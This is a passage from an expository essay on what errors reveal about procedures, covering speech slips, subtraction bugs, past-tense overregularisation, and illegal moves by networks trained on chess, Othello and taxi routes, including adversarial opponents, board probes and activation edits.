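Both collections depended on people noticing errors in conversation and writing them down. Fromkin called this a built-in fault of her method, since many errors happen when nobody can take notes and others go unheard. She was wary of hearing certain kinds of slip because she wanted to, and accepted some of them only if another listener had also heard them or the speaker had corrected them. Garrett admitted that he rarely noticed a wrong vowel unless two vowels had changed places.

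An error's frequency in a collection reflects the probability that it occurs multiplied by the probability that somebody notices it. If listeners are equally likely to notice two kinds of error, the second factor cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Garrett therefore put little weight on how common each type of error was and relied more on comparisons within a type, such as whether exchanged words came from the same clause. Listener bias is more worrying for "an arrent curgument", because a listener who expects correct English might well hear "an" when the speaker said "a".

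Recordings avoid part of the problem. Fromkin compared her slips with a smaller set that two other researchers had taken from tapes, and found no sharp differences in kind. Exchanges also occur in other languages. Butterworth's *Speech errors* (1981) quotes "Eine Sorte von Tacher", for "Eine Torte von Sacher" (a kind of cake), from a German collection published in 1895. But anyone who transcribes an error, even from a recording, still has to fit it into their own categories. Mowrey and MacKay measured muscle activity during tongue twisters in 1990 and argued that many supposed exchanges of whole sounds could be faults in the movements themselves.

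*Word Production* explains that psychologists also learned to provoke slips in the laboratory, which gave them more control than collections of natural slips did. An experimenter can decide in advance which exchanges would form real words. This has the same advantage as choosing a double-nine sum for an adding machine.

The most interesting omissions are errors that hardly ever appear. English has almost no words that begin with *sf*, and slips almost never create such a beginning, though Garrett cites a broadcaster who turned "forks and spoons" into "sforks and sfoons". Garrett thought that speakers might never plan such a sequence, or might plan it and catch it before saying it. The recorded errors could not show which explanation was right, since both predict nearly the same collection.

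### Bugs in subtraction

People who say "tathy" for "Kathy" often correct themselves at once. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky attribute such slips to performance. But a pupil who writes 305 − 148 = 243, instead of 157, may see nothing wrong with it. The pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in every column (8 − 5 = 3, 4 − 0 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2).

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described such errors as bugs, a term they borrowed from programming. They broke subtraction down into small steps, replaced one or more steps with faulty versions, and let a computer work out what each faulty procedure would answer. They could then look for the one that reproduced a pupil's answers across a whole test. These are the answers that four procedures give to three problems:

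| Procedure | 368 − 145 | 352 − 138 | 305 − 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 223 | 214 | 157 |
| Always takes the smaller digit from the larger | 223 | 226 | 243 |
| Borrows from a 0 by turning it into 9, but takes nothing from the next column | 223 | 214 | 257 |
| Takes the smaller from the larger in the units column through a single lapse | 223 | 226 | 163 |

The first problem involves no borrowing, so it can't be used to tell the procedures apart. An answer of 226 to the second shows that something has gone wrong, but it could come from either a lasting bug or a single lapse. Only the third problem has a different answer in each row.

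The exact digits provide much of the evidence. Suppose a pupil who knows how to subtract slips in 5 per cent of columns, independently, and is equally likely to write any of the nine wrong digits. The chance of getting 243 would then be (0.05 / 9)³, or about one in six million. Real slips are less random. For instance, a pupil could take the smaller digit from the larger twice in one problem through inattention. But a pupil who does so on every problem that needs borrowing, and gets all the others right, is very unlikely to be slipping. Such patterns are the main evidence for separating slips from bugs in people.

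Brown and Burton applied this to 1,325 pupils. The bug with the 0 and the smaller-from-larger bug were the two most common, and fitted 57 and 54 pupils respectively. Many others needed a combination of bugs, and well under half of the pupils as a whole had errors that bugs consistently explained. The method had plenty of freedom, too. Someone who can combine dozens of bugs at will can find a fit for many sets of answers, so a good fit on a short test is less impressive than a correct prediction on a second one. (Researchers have since fitted faulty programs to the wrong answers of language models in much the same way.)

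Second tests produced an awkward result. Kurt VanLehn found that pupils' bugs often changed between tests only days apart, and sometimes within a single test. If a bug is a stable fault, this looks like evidence against bugs. Brown and VanLehn had already proposed an explanation in 1980, which they called repair theory. A pupil who has never learned to borrow from a 0 gets stuck at the units column of 305 − 148. Instead of giving up, the pupil improvises a way past the difficulty, and there are several to choose from:

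- Add ten to the 5 without taking anything from the 0. The units column gives 15 − 8 = 7, the pupil borrows normally for the tens column, and the answer is 167.
- Pass over the 0 and borrow from the 3. The pupil then has to borrow from the same digit again for the tens column, and the answer is 67.
- Avoid borrowing and write 8 − 5 = 3. The rest proceeds normally, and the answer is 163.

Repair theory explains why a pupil's wrong answers can change while the kind of problem that causes them stays the same. The pupil is still missing the same step but uses a different repair, so the change in answers doesn't matter to a teacher. The theory also implies that some single errors are ambiguous. An answer of 163 could come from a moment's inattention or from not knowing how to borrow from a 0. A teacher can find out which by setting several more problems with a 0 in the top row.

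A tester therefore can't conclude that errors are random slips just because the wrong answers are inconsistent. They must also be inconsistent across kinds of input. Adder C, the imitator in the earlier example, also gave varying wrong digits on one kind of sum, so a missing step with several repairs could easily be mistaken for surface imitation.

### "Goed" and "membled"

Errors in subtraction show that a pupil lacks the correct procedure, but young children's errors with verbs seem to show that the child has learned a rule. Young children say "goed" and "breaked", which they rarely if ever hear from adults. A child who only repeated remembered forms could not produce "goed", so many psychologists took it as evidence of a rule for adding *-ed*.

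In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues measured how common these errors are. They examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5 per cent. They explained the low rate by supposing that children both memorise irregular forms and have the rule. On this account, children have the rule all the time, but remembering "went" normally blocks "goed", so the rule shows only when they fail to recall "went" in time. This predicts fewer errors on verbs that children hear often, because they remember those better. Marcus and colleagues did find that children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often.

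In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a rival model, a network that turned the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense through a single layer of adjustable connections. It had no rule for adding *-ed* and no separate list of exceptions. While training on 420 verbs, it regularised irregular verbs for a time, much as children do. An error like "goed" therefore could not by itself prove that a child has a rule.

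Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 by pointing to other errors the network had made. It gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "squakt" as the past tense of "squat". A procedure that copies the stem and adds an ending may wrongly produce "goed", but it cannot produce "membled". This makes "membled" an impossible error, which is much more damaging than an ordinary one. Pinker and Prince also objected that the period of childlike errors depended heavily on the training schedule, which began with ten common verbs and then added 410 others at once.

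The argument from "membled" was sound for that network but less so for networks in general, because the strange outputs partly reflected a crude way of encoding sounds and a design that could not copy a stem. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the dispute in 2018 with more modern networks and concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms did not apply to them. An impossible error can show that the system that made it did not use a particular procedure, but it cannot show that every system of the same broad type would fail in the same way.

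### Invented words and word pairs

Invented words make a cleaner test than "goed" because nobody can have memorised their plurals. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) made up 30 in each of four languages for *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. A typical question introduced one "sottle", then another, and asked what there were two of. They tested 160 people and six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek. People's accuracy ranged from 84.8 per cent in English to 95.7 per cent in Spanish. The models did about as well overall, apart from BERT, an older model that failed almost everywhere. BERT was built to fill gaps in text from a fixed vocabulary, so the format may have caused it to fail even if it had learned to form plurals.

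People and models both sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", where the scoring required "sunguses". The researchers had invented words by changing the first consonant of real ones, so "sungus" came from "fungus", and "sungi" looks like an analogy with "fungi". This shared error is no reason to think that models form plurals differently from people. The errors that only people made, such as typing mistakes and answering "computer" for "fomputer", are little evidence about how people form plurals.

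Pantelidou and colleagues put more weight on differences between languages. The models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did, and the researchers concluded that the models resemble human competence only superficially. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Four languages are very few for comparing two predictors, and the number of speakers was a proxy for the amount of training text. A system that learns a real rule should also do better with more examples, so the pattern is hardly evidence that the models imitate text rather than follow a procedure.

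Stronger evidence of imitation comes from errors that a specific surface pattern predicts. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small language model on 100 million words and tracked its grammar during training. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence breaks a particular rule, and a model that has learned the rule should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In 24 sets, the model came to give the ungrammatical sentences higher probability early in training, and in nearly all of these it still did at the end. The model did not go from right to wrong on any set.

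They suspected that the model had learned which words tend to follow which, and had then got stuck. One of their examples compares two sentences:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to.
- Patrick is about to talk to.

The second sentence is ungrammatical because it doesn't specify whom Patrick is about to talk to. But "is about" is 649 times as common in English as "is irritating". A calculation using only pairs of neighbouring words gives the good sentence an average perplexity (a measure of surprise) of 1,351 and the bad one 96. A system that relied on word pairs would therefore choose the bad sentence, as the model tended to do on this set.

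Another set comes close to supplying a diagnostic input. It pairs questions like "Whose hats should Anna wear?" with bad versions like "Whose should Anna wear hats?" (both invented for illustration). The bad version ends with "wear hats", an ordinary pair of words, and the model preferred it. With a singular noun, the bad version ends with "wear hat", which sounds wrong even out of context, and the model strongly preferred the good sentence. The rule that forbids the bad version doesn't depend on whether the noun is singular or plural, so a system applying that rule should not have changed its preference.

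Of the 24 sets with lasting errors, Manna and colleagues judged 14 suitable for testing their hypothesis. Word pairs, or in one case triples, predicted the error in 12 of these. Of 34 sets that the model had got right from early on, they judged 30 suitable, and short word sequences predicted the correct preference in all 30. The second result matters more, because if word pairs alone lead to the right answer, most of the model's apparent successes are no evidence of grammar.

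However, the researchers made these judgements by hand, knowing what the model had done, and planned to check them against an actual word-pair model. They also set aside five of the 24 sets because the test sentences seemed flawed. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to", and a preference for the common phrase "gone to" may reflect the choice of verbs more than ignorance of grammar. The model was also tiny by current standards, so the result shows how word pairs can produce lasting errors in a model of this size, but not how often they do so in larger ones.

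### Errors that never occur

Sometimes the absence of an error is revealing because a simple procedure would produce that error. To turn "The boy is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could learn this as "move the first *is*" or as "move the *is* of the main clause". Both rules work on short sentences, but the first turns "The boy who is watching Mickey is happy" into "Is the boy who watching Mickey is happy?"

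Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by prompting 30 children, aged three to five, to ask such questions. The children made many errors, but none of them produced the question that the first rule predicts. Crain and Nakayama concluded that children's rules refer to sentence structure from the start, and saw this as support for the view that children are born with that tendency.

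An error that nobody has seen may still be possible. If 30 children had each asked five usable questions without making the error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2 per cent. The true limit would be higher because questions from the same child are not independent. Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine reported in 2008 that children do occasionally make the supposedly absent error. The errors that Crain and Nakayama observed are also ambiguous. In a common one, "Is the boy who is watching Mickey is happy?", the child added an "is" at the front and kept the other two. Since those two are the same word, nobody can tell which one the child copied.

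The more serious objection is that a learner could avoid the error without knowing about clauses, because "who is" is a common pair of words and "who watching" is a very rare one. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed in 2005 that such statistics, taken from speech to children, were enough to choose the correct question. Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues replied in 2008 that the method succeeds because pairs like "who is" happen to be common, and that it does much worse on questions built in other ways. They kept the grammatical rule and removed the surface cue, as Manna and colleagues did with singular nouns.

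In a 2020 paper, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen also ran a version of this test on networks trained from scratch. They trained the networks on examples that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. The results varied with design details that had no obvious connection to grammar. Across this task and a second one, only building the sentence's tree structure into the network consistently favoured the structural rule. Training examples that fit two rules therefore do not determine which one a network will learn.

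If children never say "Is the boy who watching Mickey is happy?", that is strong evidence against their using the rule "move the first *is*", because the rule would produce this error every time. It is little evidence against their relying on familiar word pairs, because children who did that would avoid the error too.

### Similar errors from different damage

Neuropsychologists have often used the types of errors people make after a brain injury to work out which part of a mental procedure the injury affected. Some people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, read "peach" as "apricot", which is related in meaning. They may also read "cot" as "cat", which only looks similar. The natural inference is that they have two faults, one in processing meaning and the other in processing letters.

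Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice tested this inference in 1991 on a neural network they had trained to turn the letters of 40 short words into sets of features representing the words' meanings. They damaged its connections at points they chose, some close to the letters and others close to the meanings, and compared the errors. Damage at any of these points tended to produce some words that looked like the right one, some that were close to it in meaning, and some that resembled it in both ways.

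The reason is that the letters gave the network a rough starting point, and further connections then pulled it towards the nearest meaning it had learned. Words that looked alike tended to start close together, even if their meanings were very different. Damage near the letters could shift the starting point so that it led to a different word. Damage near the meanings could make the same starting point lead to a different word. In both cases the network might settle on a word with a similar meaning or on one with similar letters. A clinician who saw only the mixture of errors would have had little chance of telling which connections Hinton and Shallice had damaged.

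## Rule violations by networks trained on games and routes

Illegal moves are easier to study than slips of the tongue. Psychologists who collected slips depended on listeners to notice them, whereas a short program can check every move a network makes. Researchers can also choose the training games, decide whether the network receives the board as input, and set up any position.

### Sorting illegal chess moves

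*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* shows how the different kinds of illegal move change with training. The researchers trained networks of the same design on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 well-played games. They then gave each network the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game and the starting square of the next move, and the network had to supply the finishing square. In a second version, the starting square belonged to a different piece that also had a legal move. These are the illegal answers per 1,000 positions, with the second version in brackets:

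| Kind of error | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece cannot move that way | 168 (173) | 16 (15) | 1 (4) |
| Another piece is in the way | 48 (90) | 30 (54) | 10 (26) |
| The player's own king is left in check | 40 (80) | 25 (72) | 12 (49) |

Errors in how a piece moves almost disappear with more training, while errors involving blocked paths and checks decline slowly. Moving a piece correctly requires information about only one square, but avoiding the other two errors requires the positions of several pieces, so a poor record of the board would produce this pattern.

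Both versions use the same lists of moves, so the network's record of the board should be about equally good in both. But in the second version (figures in brackets), where the network had to move a piece that the player had not chosen, the network trained on the largest set made 2.6 times as many blocked-path errors and four times as many exposed-king errors. The researchers suggest that the network may be mimicking the avoidance of such moves instead of having learned a general method. Part of the gap arises because the second version required many more king moves, which are riskier. But among moves by kings that were not in check, 10 per cent were errors in the second version (31 of 296), against 4 per cent in the first (4 of 101).

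The researchers attribute the first kind of error to the network losing track of which piece is on the starting square. To test this, they added the names of pieces to a random quarter of the moves in the smallest training set, but not to the test games. Errors of the first kind fell from 168 to 20. Blocked-path errors rose slightly, from 48 to 58, and exposed-king errors hardly changed. This supports their explanation, although the names could also have made it easier to learn how each piece moves.

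*Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* reports bishop errors that are more plausibly explained by a badly learned rule. GPT-2 produced sentences such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4", and 0.32 per cent of its moves were ones the named piece cannot make. When the researchers cut the training text from about 800,000 lines to 50,000, the error rate for bishops rose from 0.35 to 63 per cent, while the rate for rooks never went above 0.13 per cent. Poor tracking of the pieces alone should have caused errors with both.

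### Two error rates in Othello

Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on two very different collections of games. One had 20 million games of random legal moves. The other had about 140,000 championship games, and they used four-fifths of these for training. The network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after the random games and 5.17 per cent of the time after the championship games. The second rate amounts to about three illegal moves in a full game. (An untrained network was wrong 93 per cent of the time.)

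These rates cover only the top choice and average over whole games. Cao and colleagues instead calculated the total probability that a network trained on the random games assigns to illegal moves. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent at the 58th move.

Readers of gjm's *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), a forum post about the Othello study, debated why the network learned the rules so much worse from good games than from random ones. gjm first suggested that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. A commenter called Vaniver thought that expert games might be compatible with several different sets of rules. Another commenter gave an example from chess, where a pawn that reaches the far side of the board must become another piece. Strong players nearly always choose a queen, so someone who learned only from their games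 would need to see a great many to find out what else is allowed.

gjm replied that this could not explain illegal moves. A network that believed some legal moves to be forbidden would have learned a rule that is too strict, and it would still play only legal moves. To make an illegal one, it needs a rule that is too loose somewhere. That is correct as far as it goes, but expert games can leave a rule too loose as well, because they never show a player trying an illegal move and failing.

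The commenter who gave the chess example then suggested that the network might lose track of the board, like someone playing blindfold. An error rate of 0.01 per cent might come entirely from faulty reconstructions of the board, even if the network had learned the rules perfectly. On this view, the illegal-move rate combines errors about the board with errors about the rules, and nobody can tell from the rate alone how much each contributes.

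gjm eventually settled on a simpler explanation for the gap between the two networks, which was that one had seen far more games. The post's author regretted that nobody had trained a network on a random collection as small as the championship one. Chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained later come close to supplying this comparison. After 500,000 random games, 96.3 per cent of a network's moves were legal, and after 500,000 high-quality games the figure was 96.4 per cent. With 10 million random games it was 99.86 per cent, and with 8 million games by a strong chess program it was 99.77 per cent. At least in chess, then, the number of games seems to matter much more than their quality for legality on ordinary test games.

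### Showing the network the board

The commenter also predicted that a network given the full position instead of the list of moves would make illegal moves at a rate much closer to zero, failing only in strange cases such as unusual promotions.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer on chess. It received a written description of the board and learned to copy the move preferred by the chess program Stockfish in more than 500 million positions. They removed from the training data every position that could arise only through promotion, such as one with three white queens, to use as unfamiliar tests.

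| Positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles and ordinary test positions | 100% |
| Full games of standard chess | 99.92% |
| Puzzles that require an earlier promotion | 99.6% |
| Positions from real games with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.45% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

The prediction was partly right. The network made no illegal moves in 2,000 familiar positions, which by the rule of three puts its error rate there below about 0.15 per cent. But its rate in full games was 0.08 per cent, while the best of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, which was never given the board, had a rate of 0.02 per cent on test games. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and training and were tested on different positions. Still, it gives little reason to think that most illegal moves by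 chess networks result from having to reconstruct the board.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the errors in full games may come from promotions, which produced unfamiliar boards on 0.29 per cent of the network's turns. Those boards seem too rare to account for the errors. If the network erred on 2.8 per cent of them, as it did in the test with extra pieces, they would add only about 0.008 percentage points to its error rate, a tenth of what needs explaining.

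The puzzles provide better clues. The network made four illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, all by moving a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king from attack. A pinned piece was present in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually handled pins correctly. It can't have lost track of the game, because it was given the board position. In one of the four puzzles, the illegal queen move would have given checkmate if the queen had been free to move. That looks like a case of the outweighed rule, in which the network's tendency to choose winning moves was stronger than whatever it had learned about pins. But the network may instead have learned a rule about pins that fails in a few configurations, and four errors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

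### Two histories, one state

Counting illegal moves can also make a network look better than it is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified form of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model that keeps no record of the board could give each column a probability of one in seven on every move. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its next move is certain to be legal in more than 99 per cent of all possible positions, because so few of them have a full column.

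Such a model would begin to make errors when the first column filled up. Catching it earlier requires checking more than the next move. Vafa and colleagues based their tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem about finite-state machines. In a machine with no redundant states, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both.

They applied this to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. A route consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. The test of whether a network treats equivalent histories alike works as follows:

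1. Choose a state and two different routes that lead to it.
2. Count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1 per cent.
3. Look for a continuation that the network accepts after one route and rejects after the other.

A pair of routes passes if the test finds no such continuation. A second test uses pairs of routes that lead to different states and measures how many of the continuations that should distinguish them the network gets right.

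Vafa and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with slightly altered distances (to imitate traffic), and random walks. After each list of directions, the network's preferred next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. The other results were much worse:

| Training routes | Equivalent histories treated alike | Separating continuations found | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
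|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A network can fail the first test without ever making an illegal turn if it gives some legal turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after another, on either side of the test's cutoff. Balogh and Jelasity object to the test because its result depends on this arbitrary cutoff. The objection is strongest for networks trained on shortest paths, because that training favours low probabilities for legal turns that lead the wrong way.

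The detour test needs no cutoff. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's next turn with a different legal one as it produced a route, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1 per cent chance of this at each turn, the network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes only 69 per cent of the time. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly two-thirds of routes would have had no detour. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make a route invalid. With a 10 per cent chance, fewer than one route in ten was valid. A driver with a map of the city could have reached the destination despite the detours, because every street was still open.

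The network trained on random walks was much more robust. Even when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns, 74 per cent of its routes were valid. Random walks include plenty of turns in the wrong direction, so a route with detours resembled the routes in this network's training data.

### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They began with the true intersections and sampled 6,400 routes. Their program placed each route on real streets where it could and added a false street only when a turn would otherwise have been impossible. The published map for the network trained on random walks is full of false streets. Some have a label such as "northwest" but run east, and others would need flyovers across several blocks.

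A network that is rarely wrong can still produce such a map, because a few thousand routes contain many turns and each false turn adds a false street. To test whether occasional slips by a network with an accurate map would produce as many errors in the map, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

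This is a good example of specifying a noise term in advance. The researchers stated what random slips should look like, and the network's errors looked different. The comparison rules out independent slips of that kind, but not every way a network with a correct map could fail. For instance, it might track its position incorrectly and continue with directions that would be right a few blocks away. In the comparison routes, everything after a mislabelled turn still followed the true path, so a position error could force the program to draw longer and stranger streets than mislabelling does.

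The false streets and the failures after detours are also less closely connected than they seem. The published map came from the only one of the three networks that handled detours well, though the maps from the other two were incoherent too. A network can therefore navigate reliably, even through fairly disruptive detours, when its map is incoherent.

The same tests gave a clearer result for the two Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and still produced nearly perfect games when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it failed as soon as the researchers replaced its moves. Its 5 per cent error rate on ordinary games, if anything, understated the problem.

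### Playing to make a network break the rules

Balogh and Jelasity tried to provoke errors by building opponents that play legal chess and try to make a network reply with an illegal move. They were testing for soundness, which means never answering a valid list of moves with an illegal one. A sound network may leave out some legal moves, because learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone is impossible in general, whereas learning to produce only legal ones is possible under reasonable assumptions.

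The researchers trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three of the collections had random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others had 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White, and 16 million games played by people on the website Lichess. The first method was ordinary next-token training. The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves, so it learned directly which moves were legal and not only which ones players chose. The other two methods repeated the first two but also trained a board-reading probe together with the network.

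Each network played Black in 1,000 games that began with ten moves from its training data. White's moves came from one of five opponents:

- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent picks the legal move that the network itself considers most probable.
- The surprising opponent picks the legal move that the network considers least probable, an idea borrowed from Vafa and colleagues.
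- The board-confusing opponent picks the legal move after which the probe's reading of the board is least accurate.
- The searching opponent tries every legal move and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The table shows how often three of the networks with ordinary next-token training broke the rules before the game ended:

| Opponent | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
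|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 67% | 11% |
| Cooperative | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| Surprising | 95% | 52% | about 7% |
| Board-confusing | 89% | 54% | about 6% |
| Searching | 99.6% | 97% | about 39% |

The network in the middle column made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time on test games, but the searching opponent beat it in nearly every game. The same opponent succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of games against all the networks trained on 500,000 or 2 million random games. Most of the opponents succeeded more often when Balogh and Jelasity sampled from the network's four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. A second set of 24 networks, with a newer design based on Meta's LLaMA models, was even less sound.

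Not all of these failures are evidence about the networks' grasp of chess, though. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable past that length. GPT-2 has a separate set of adjustable numbers for each position in its input, and training never adjusted those for the later positions, so even a network that understood chess perfectly could fail there. The LLaMA networks encode positions differently, and some of them could still make legal moves after move 150. Balogh and Jelasity take the failures in long games as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract record of the board, which would work at any length. The uncertainty about the cause matters most for the networks trained on all the legal options, which often survived until about move 150. The searching opponent's successes are more informative, because it needed only about 50 moves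 on average against the network in the middle column.

A network can also break the rules by ending the game too early. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the searching opponent caused an illegal move in 45 per cent of games and a false ending in 50 per cent.

False endings also explain why the Lichess network did worse against the cooperative opponent than against the random one. It made an illegal move in only 3 per cent of the cooperative games, but ended the game too early in 21 per cent. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games ended before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned after a blunder. The network's false endings were therefore impossible under the rules of chess, but may have been sensible predictions of what people do next.

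### Unfamiliar openings

The Lichess network had looked by far the most robust of the three. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, which kept its games close to those it had seen in training. They therefore replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The searching opponent's success rate rose from about 39 per cent to 67 per cent after 20 such moves, 79 per cent after 40 and 86 per cent after 60. Even the random opponent's rate rose from 11 to 50 per cent with the longest openings.

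They conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules of the game. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would fail in this way. But random openings also leave pieces on squares where they rarely stand in human games, and a network that had learned the rules and tracked the board might reconstruct such positions less accurately. To separate the two explanations, one could test the network on equally strange positions reached by more familiar sequences of moves, or on ordinary positions reached by strange sequences.

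### Seven types of error

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the networks' errors into seven types, in the hope that the type would indicate the cause:

| Type of error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1. Moving from an empty square | Wrong board |
| 2. Moving an opponent's piece | Wrong board |
| 3. Choosing a piece that has no legal move | Wrong board or missing rule |
| 4. Moving a piece in a direction it cannot go | Wrong board or missing rule |
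| 5. Other illegal moves, such as jumping over a piece or castling wrongly | Wrong board or missing rule |
| 6. Writing something that is not a move | Faulty notation |
| 7. Ending the game too early | Wrong board, missing rule or wrong record of the game's history |

Only the first two types clearly point to a wrong board, though the second could also come from getting only the turn wrong. Types 3 and 5 were always among the most common, and both are ambiguous. The searching opponent produced more errors of types 3, 4 and 5 than the other opponents did.

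*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* attributes the fourth type to the network losing track of a piece. Balogh and Jelasity think it could equally come from the network not having learned how the piece moves. The earlier experiment with piece names favours the first explanation for small training sets, but nobody has shown that this explanation holds for networks trained on millions of games.

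The piece involved depended on the training. Networks trained on random games, or on all the legal options, mostly made their rule-related errors with the king. Networks with ordinary next-token training on the large human and Stockfish collections mostly made them with pawns. A king's legal moves depend on which squares the opponent attacks, and a pawn's depend on whether it is capturing and whether it has moved before. Both kinds of error could come from a faulty representation of the board or a faulty rule, so the type of piece does not show which was at fault either.

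### Checking illegal moves against the probed board

A probe allows a more direct test of the lost-board explanation. If a network moves a bishop through a pawn that is missing from the board the probe decodes, the move is legal on that board, which suggests that the network applied the rule correctly to a wrong board state.

Balogh and Jelasity made this comparison for the illegal moves that the board-confusing opponent caused. With the two collections of 500,000 games, 26 to 58 per cent of these moves were legal on the decoded board, compared with only 2 to 19 per cent with the three largest collections.

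Their paper defines these percentages as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board in the table's caption, but as the share that are also illegal there in the main text. The caption must be right, because Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the low figures that the opponent did not succeed by misleading the probe, and this follows only if few of the moves were legal on the decoded board. The accuracy of the probes also supports the caption. Those trained together with the networks on the largest collections identified practically every piece correctly in ordinary games, so a move that is illegal on the true board should nearly always be illegal on the decoded board too.

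The high percentages for the small collections are weaker evidence for intact rules than they seem, because the probes there were much less accurate. For the network with ordinary next-token training on 500,000 random games, the probe got only 60 per cent of the pieces right. When a probe misreads that many pieces, some illegal moves will look legal by chance. Judging whether that network's 39 per cent is high would require knowing how often a move that is illegal on the true board becomes legal on a board with a similar number of unrelated mistakes.

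The low percentages have a different weakness, because the network may choose its moves from some other record, which could be wrong while the decoded board is right. Balogh and Jelasity themselves argue that the decoded board has little to do with the network's choice of move. They calculated which small change to the last layer's activity would most improve the probe's reading and which would most improve the predicted move. In every network, the two changes were almost at right angles to each other. Training the probe together with the network made the decoded board far more accurate but barely reduced the number of illegal moves.

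If they are right about this, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the network had lost track of the board, because it examined a board that the network was not using. But the right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle. The last layer also has to turn the network's information into a move, so the network could use a record of the board in its middle layers and keep only a by-product of it at the end. Neither result comes from changing the decoded board and checking whether the move changes, as Li and colleagues did in Othello.

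## Inside an Othello network when it breaks the rules

Li and colleagues needed a reliable reading of the board before they could edit it. Their first probes were linear: they only multiplied the network's activity values by fixed weights and added the results. These probes were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares, whichever of the network's eight layers they read. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. Such a probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the move list, so Li and colleagues also trained some on a network with random weights. Those were wrong about a quarter of the squares, which suggests that the trained network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation.

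*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network codes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. When Black is about to play G2 in the earlier example, the white disc on E4 counts as "yours". With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Working out a disc's colour from them requires an XOR of two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute.

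### Editing the board

Li and colleagues changed a disc by adjusting the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated this in each layer from the fourth onwards, because the next layer could restore the original disc if they edited only one. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a fixed pattern of activity for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

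Both groups scored the edits the same way. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable squares and counted the illegal squares on that list plus the legal squares missing from it.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
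| Change a disc's colour, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a pattern (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
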